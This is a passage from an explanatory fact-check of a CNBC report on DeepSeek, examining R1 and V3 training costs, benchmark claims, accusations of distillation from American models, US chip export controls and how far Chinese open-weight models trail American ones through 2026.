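The cost of using a model matters more to most customers than the cost of training it, and Baker calculated that R1 cost 93% less to use than o1. Part of the saving came from a technique that DeepSeek had introduced with V2. While a model writes, the chips keep a record of the earlier text in memory, and DeepSeek compressed that record by about 93%, so the same hardware could serve more people. Patel and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek was also selling access at cost to win customers. They added that Google had released a cheaper reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and had received hardly any attention for it. CNBC did not tell viewers that an American company was already competing on price.

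In September 2025 DeepSeek published a cost for R1 as well, in the journal *Nature*. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a total of 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason by trial and error, took 101,000 of those hours, preparing examples took 5,000 and R1 itself took 41,000. DeepSeek ran 512 H800 GPUs for about 198 hours on R1-Zero and 80 on R1.

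This figure, too, covers only the final run. R1 starts from V3's pre-trained weights, so the $294,000 comes on top of the earlier $5.6 million, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains. The total is just under $5.9 million. DeepSeek also ran preparatory experiments with a smaller model on A100s, which the table leaves out. In January, Patel and colleagues had written that the R1 paper gave no computing figures because they would reveal more chips than DeepSeek admitted to having. The *Nature* figures don't support this suspicion, since 512 chips is a quarter of the cluster that DeepSeek had already described for V3, but a figure for one run can't show how many chips the company owned.

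### Checking the benchmark claims

Bosa said that V3 beat its American rivals on four tests, almost certainly the ones below. The scores come from Liu and colleagues.

| Test | V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500 maths problems, % correct) | 90.2 | 73.8 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
| AIME 2024 (a US school maths competition, % correct) | 39.2 | 23.3 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
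| Codeforces (programming contests, % of competitors beaten) | 51.6 | 25.3 | 23.6 | 20.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software bugs, % fixed) | 42.0 | 24.5 | 38.8 | 50.8 |

The claim is right for the first three tests and wrong for the fourth, where Claude led V3 by almost nine points. The paper says that V3 trails Claude on engineering tasks, so CNBC could have avoided the error. The error matters because the fourth test involves fixing bugs in existing software, which is much closer to what programmers do at work than winning a contest. V3 also did worse than GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, scoring 24.9% against 38.2%.

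CNBC calls these "third-party benchmark tests" in its description of the video. Other people wrote the tests, but DeepSeek ran them on its own model and on its competitors'. Because V3's weights were public, outsiders could repeat the work. Paul Gauthier ran the coding test he had written and V3 scored 48.4%, close to the 49.6% in DeepSeek's table.

A model can also score well because the test questions were in its training text. DeepSeek filtered out passages that matched them, but Guo and colleagues concede that this would miss paraphrases, and that tests from before 2024 may be affected. A better check is the 2024 Chinese national maths olympiad, held after V3's training text ended in July 2024. V3 scored 43.2%, against 13.1% for Claude and 10.8% for GPT-4o. Skill in Chinese doesn't explain the lead, because Alibaba's Qwen2.5 scored only 15.9%. The V3 paper attributes much of the result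 to the reasoning examples from R1.

Bosa's other claim, that R1 beat o1 on some tests, is accurate. Guo and colleagues give scores for both models on ten tests, and each model wins five. R1's leads are small, such as 79.8% to 79.2% on AIME and 49.2% to 48.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of o1's are much larger, such as 61.7% to 53.3% on Gauthier's coding test and 47.0% to 30.1% on SimpleQA. DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because o1 was hard to access from mainland China, so the test conditions may have differed, and a gap of less than a point means little. Patel and colleagues accused DeepSeek of leaving out tests that R1 didn't win, though DeepSeek's own table includes five that R1 lost.

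On the day the video came out, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in an independent ranking by Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranking was adjusted for the answers' length and formatting.

Wang's claim that R1 led or tied on Humanity's Last Exam rests on tests by his own company, Scale. Scale had no obvious reason to favor DeepSeek, although Wang wanted Americans to take Chinese competition seriously. DeepSeek's main comparison of R1 with other models doesn't include the exam. No model had scored above 10%, so any lead was small. In early February OpenAI released Deep Research, a system that could search the web while it worked, and it scored 26.6%.

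## Copying, chip controls and the US–China gap since the broadcast

### Whether DeepSeek trained on ChatGPT's answers

Bosa suspected copying because V3's reply to her had identified it as GPT-4. A language model can't look up who built it, and outputs whatever name its training made most likely. The reply is therefore good evidence that V3's training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show how they got there, since, as Srinivas had told Bosa, the web is full of them. A company that copied deliberately could also have deleted every sentence that mentioned ChatGPT, so a model that outputs its correct name may still be a copy.

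OpenAI was in a better position to know, since it can see which accounts send unusual numbers of requests. On 29 January 2025 it told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek. At about the same time, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had noticed people they believed were linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in autumn 2024. Neither company published the records, so outsiders couldn't judge how much data this was or what DeepSeek did with it.

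DeepSeek's account is close to the explanation Srinivas gave Bosa. In material published with the September 2025 *Nature* paper, its researchers wrote that V3's pre-training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books. They said that some of the pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models and that V3 may have learned from them, but that DeepSeek had not added such text on purpose. According to the V3 paper, DeepSeek's own models wrote the examples used in post-training. DeepSeek's account would explain why V3 called itself GPT-4. But DeepSeek has not released the training text, and its account does not cover what it used to train the earlier models that wrote the examples.

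Three US security agencies made a much broader accusation in September 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They say that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "critical core" of how the six companies develop models, and say that DeepSeek used it to train both V3 and R1.

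The agencies list twelve models that DeepSeek copied, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. Most of the twelve came out after R1, so DeepSeek can't have used them for the models in Bosa's report, though it may have used them for its 2025 updates to V3 and R1. The accusation about the original V3 depends mainly on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list and came out early enough.

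The NSA, CISA and FBI also call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. At GPT-4o's list price in late 2024, $10 per million output tokens, a billion tokens would have cost $10,000, so even several billion would hardly change the total. The agencies' claim that copying saved DeepSeek research and computing is stronger. Copying can't have saved most of the pre-training, because V3 learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, and ten billion copied tokens would be less than a thousandth of that. But post-training needs far fewer examples, so a few good answers from a stronger model can help a lot.

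Chinese researchers have described training their models on the output of US ones. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one project from November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba's own researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models. These projects show that distillation is routine in China, but they all improved an existing or smaller model, so they are weak evidence about how companies build their largest ones.

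A US official told Reuters that large-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. V3 partly supports the second view, because its architecture, which anyone can inspect, reduced the computation it needed. Distillation isn't illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms. When American officials raised distillation in Chengdu in July 2026, the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and made no firm commitments.

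### Whether DeepSeek got round the chip rules

Distillation also reduces the need for computing power, which Chinese companies find hard to get. The US government first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, limiting chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. The H800 had slower links, so Nvidia could legally sell it in China for about a year. In October 2023 the government changed the criteria and banned exports of the H800 to China.

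DeepSeek trained V3 about a year after that ban, but the rules restrict sales, so a Chinese company could keep using chips it had already bought. DeepSeek appears to have used H800s that it bought before October 2023, which would have broken no rule. Nvidia had designed the H800 to fit just under the limit, and DeepSeek was one of the customers. It is therefore unfair to say that DeepSeek sidestepped the rules unless it also had chips that were never legal to sell to China.

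Wang's claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s would have meant that it had obtained chips barred from export to China. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had repeated the number in interviews, but corrected himself a few days after the video in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He wrote that the reported 50,000 were a mixture of H100s, H800s and the still weaker H20s, which Nvidia could then sell to China. The estimate came from SemiAnalysis, and Amodei wasn't sure it was true. He inferred that any H100s must have been smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export controls.

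A much lower figure appeared in July 2026, when a transcript of a meeting between Liang Wenfeng and investors began circulating in China. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reports that DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and that most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. The H20s may explain part of the difference, because it takes many of them to match one H100 in training. But if most of the hardware was new in 2026, DeepSeek must have had far less when the video came out than SemiAnalysis thought. Liang also had a stake in the figure, because he was raising money to buy more chips and would have had good reason not to mention any smuggled ones.

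The transcript is probably genuine. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (Li and Wen, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that an investor in DeepSeek confirmed it and that the meeting took place in May. Fortune's *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026) says that Bloomberg had not verified the text, but that Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the reports of his comments.

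### Whether scarcity made DeepSeek efficient

Srinivas had told Bosa that necessity drove DeepSeek's engineers to build something more efficient. Amodei disagreed, writing that DeepSeek "were not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies" and that its engineers were simply very talented. He also argued, as SemiAnalysis did, that falling costs were normal. In his view, V3 was somewhat weaker than American models from earlier in 2024 and no cheaper than the usual yearly fall in costs would predict. If companies with plenty of chips were cutting costs just as quickly, a chip shortage isn't needed to explain V3's cost.

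Amodei's case has two weak points. He competes with DeepSeek and was arguing for stricter controls, and his claim about DeepSeek's resources depends on the estimate of 50,000 chips. He had said the estimate might be wrong, and Liang's figure makes it look too high.

Liang has consistently described chips as his main problem. In July 2024 he told a Chinese interviewer that the American ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money, was holding DeepSeek back. In the 2026 transcript he goes further and says that every visible difference between Chinese and American companies, even in talent, results from a difference in computing power. He said American companies might be running out of benefits from larger models, but DeepSeek had never had enough chips to find out. He thought DeepSeek would need 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest to train a model as big as the largest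 American ones, and more for research.

He partly agrees with Srinivas about efficiency. He tells the investors that when computing is limited, a company that uses it better can build a larger model, and that DeepSeek makes this a priority, which big companies may not. But Li and Wen also quote him as saying that his staff want ordinary people to be able to afford the models, a reason unrelated to export controls. The controls probably encouraged DeepSeek to save computing, but they also kept it from training the models it wanted to.

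### How the rules have changed

Amodei wanted chip controls to keep China behind in AI, not just to keep chips from DeepSeek. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans would need millions of chips, and thought that a smuggler could hide a billion dollars' worth but not a hundred billion. Good controls could therefore work even if some chips were smuggled through.

The US has both tightened and loosened its chip controls since then. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, which stopped sales, and that summer it let them resume. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. The administration had also dropped a rule from the last days of Joe Biden's presidency that would have limited chip sales to most of the world.

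That left a gap, because Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries without importing them. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. The authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips into China and have opened a criminal investigation. Renting complicates Amodei's argument about smuggling, because chips in a Malaysian data centre can train a Chinese model without crossing the Chinese border.

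On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to close this gap. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and certain other countries must now identify their end users. Sellers also need additional licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, calls it an interim final rule, which means it took effect immediately but the department can still revise it. The rule's effect will depend on whether the data centres report their customers honestly.

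### How far Chinese models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model in December 2026 is Chinese and about three months behind the best closed American one. It measures the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that matched each open model's score on a combined index of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

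By the same method, R1 was 130 days behind when it was released. OpenAI had released o1-preview, an early version of o1, 130 days earlier, on 12 September 2024. So R1 was slightly further behind the frontier than DeepSeek's comparison with the finished o1 suggested.

Other measurements give larger gaps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average gap for 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't train for questions they have never seen. In May, Liang estimated that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind, with about a twentieth of the American leaders' computing power. Public scores also leave out the stronger models that labs keep private.

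There is less agreement on whether China has gained ground since the video. The 17-test comparison found the smallest gap around the release of R1. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses a different combined index, finds the widest gap, nearly ten months, for V3, released only a month before R1. It finds that the gap later shrank to between two and three and a half months. The trend therefore depends on which of the two models is taken as the starting point.

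DeepSeek no longer leads the Chinese companies. Its V4 Pro model, released on 24 April 2026, was only 2.2 months behind on the second index, the smallest gap recorded. Someone who worked on the 17-test comparison had expected it to narrow the gap further, according to the discussion under *How far behind are open models*. By July, attention had moved to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3 (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*).

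The American security agencies say that Moonshot trained K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had been public for only about six weeks when Shen's report came out, so it could have helped only with the last stages of training. Still, if the accusation is true, it shows how distillation could shorten the gap, and it would explain why Chinese companies follow closely without getting ahead.

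### American companies and Chinese models

Srinivas worried that American developers would build on Chinese open models, and many now do. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that even prominent American developers have released products based on them. Perplexity was an early example. In February 2025 it published R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. This partly answers Bosa's concern about censorship, because a company that has a model's weights can change the model's political behaviour, although most companies that download one won't.

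The models have also become more useful. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that R1 impressed people but did little economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and Z.AI's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay for closed models to do. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, that found Chinese open models far cheaper to use.

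American politicians began trying to restrict Chinese AI almost immediately. Texas banned DeepSeek's app from government devices on 31 January 2025, and that week Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to prohibit imports of Chinese AI. These measures address different risks. The app sends users' data to DeepSeek, which gives a government a clear reason to keep it off official phones. Model weights that a company runs on its own computers send nothing back, although they could contain political bias or hidden faults. A general ban would also hurt American developers, who would have to pay for closed models or use other open models that are, on Raschka's figures, about three months further behind.

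### Spending on AI after January 2025

Bosa's cost comparison suggested that American companies were spending too much, and investors seemed to agree for one day, but the companies went on to spend far more. Google's capital spending was a little over $50 billion in 2024, and its parent, Alphabet, plans to spend up to $205 billion in 2026. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The plans that Fortune listed in October 2026 total up to $740 billion for that year.

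Amodei had predicted this in January 2025. If a new method halved the cost of training a $100 million model, a company could build the same model for $50 million or spend the full $100 million on a better one. He argued that better models are worth so much that companies nearly always choose to build them, so lower costs lead to more spending. The figures since then fit his argument, but they don't prove that the investment will pay off. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the building boom had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they were spending more cash than they took in.

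DeepSeek now needs large sums too. In June 2026 it closed its first round of outside funding at $7 billion, 1,250 times the widely cited $5.6 million. Liang put in two-fifths of it himself. He told the investors that spending all of it would not be enough to train a model as large as the world's largest.

### How Srinivas's forecasts turned out

Srinivas was certain that 2025 would bring a cheap open model at least as good as GPT-4o, probably from a company other than OpenAI. R1 met this description before CNBC broadcast the forecast. No closed model before o1-preview had reached R1's score on Raschka's index, so R1 scored higher than the May 2024 GPT-4o. Srinivas also predicted, without giving a date, that open models would match existing ones at a fifth to a tenth of the price. R1 fulfilled this forecast too, since using it cost less than a tenth as much as using o1.

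He was also right that several companies would have reasoning models by the end of the year. Google and DeepSeek already had them when the video came out, and Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI followed in February. Amodei explained that this was easy at the time because companies were still spending so little on the new stage of training that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so any company with a good base model could build a reasoning model.

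Srinivas expected reasoning models to start becoming commodities, and this has only partly happened. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, calls the growth of open models in 2025 a "Cambrian Explosion" and says that prices fall sharply once an open model can do a task. But the best closed models are being used for increasingly valuable work, and many customers still pay extra for that.

Srinivas's forecast about Meta was his least accurate. He had expected Meta to provide the open model that American developers would build on, but by December 2026 the best American open model came from Amazon. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, using two of the techniques he had admired in V3, a mixture of experts and 8-bit training. Meta said that Maverick, the larger of the two models it released, was comparable to V3 in reasoning and coding while using fewer than half as many parameters per token.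 That was a good result for efficiency, but DeepSeek had already improved V3 by then.
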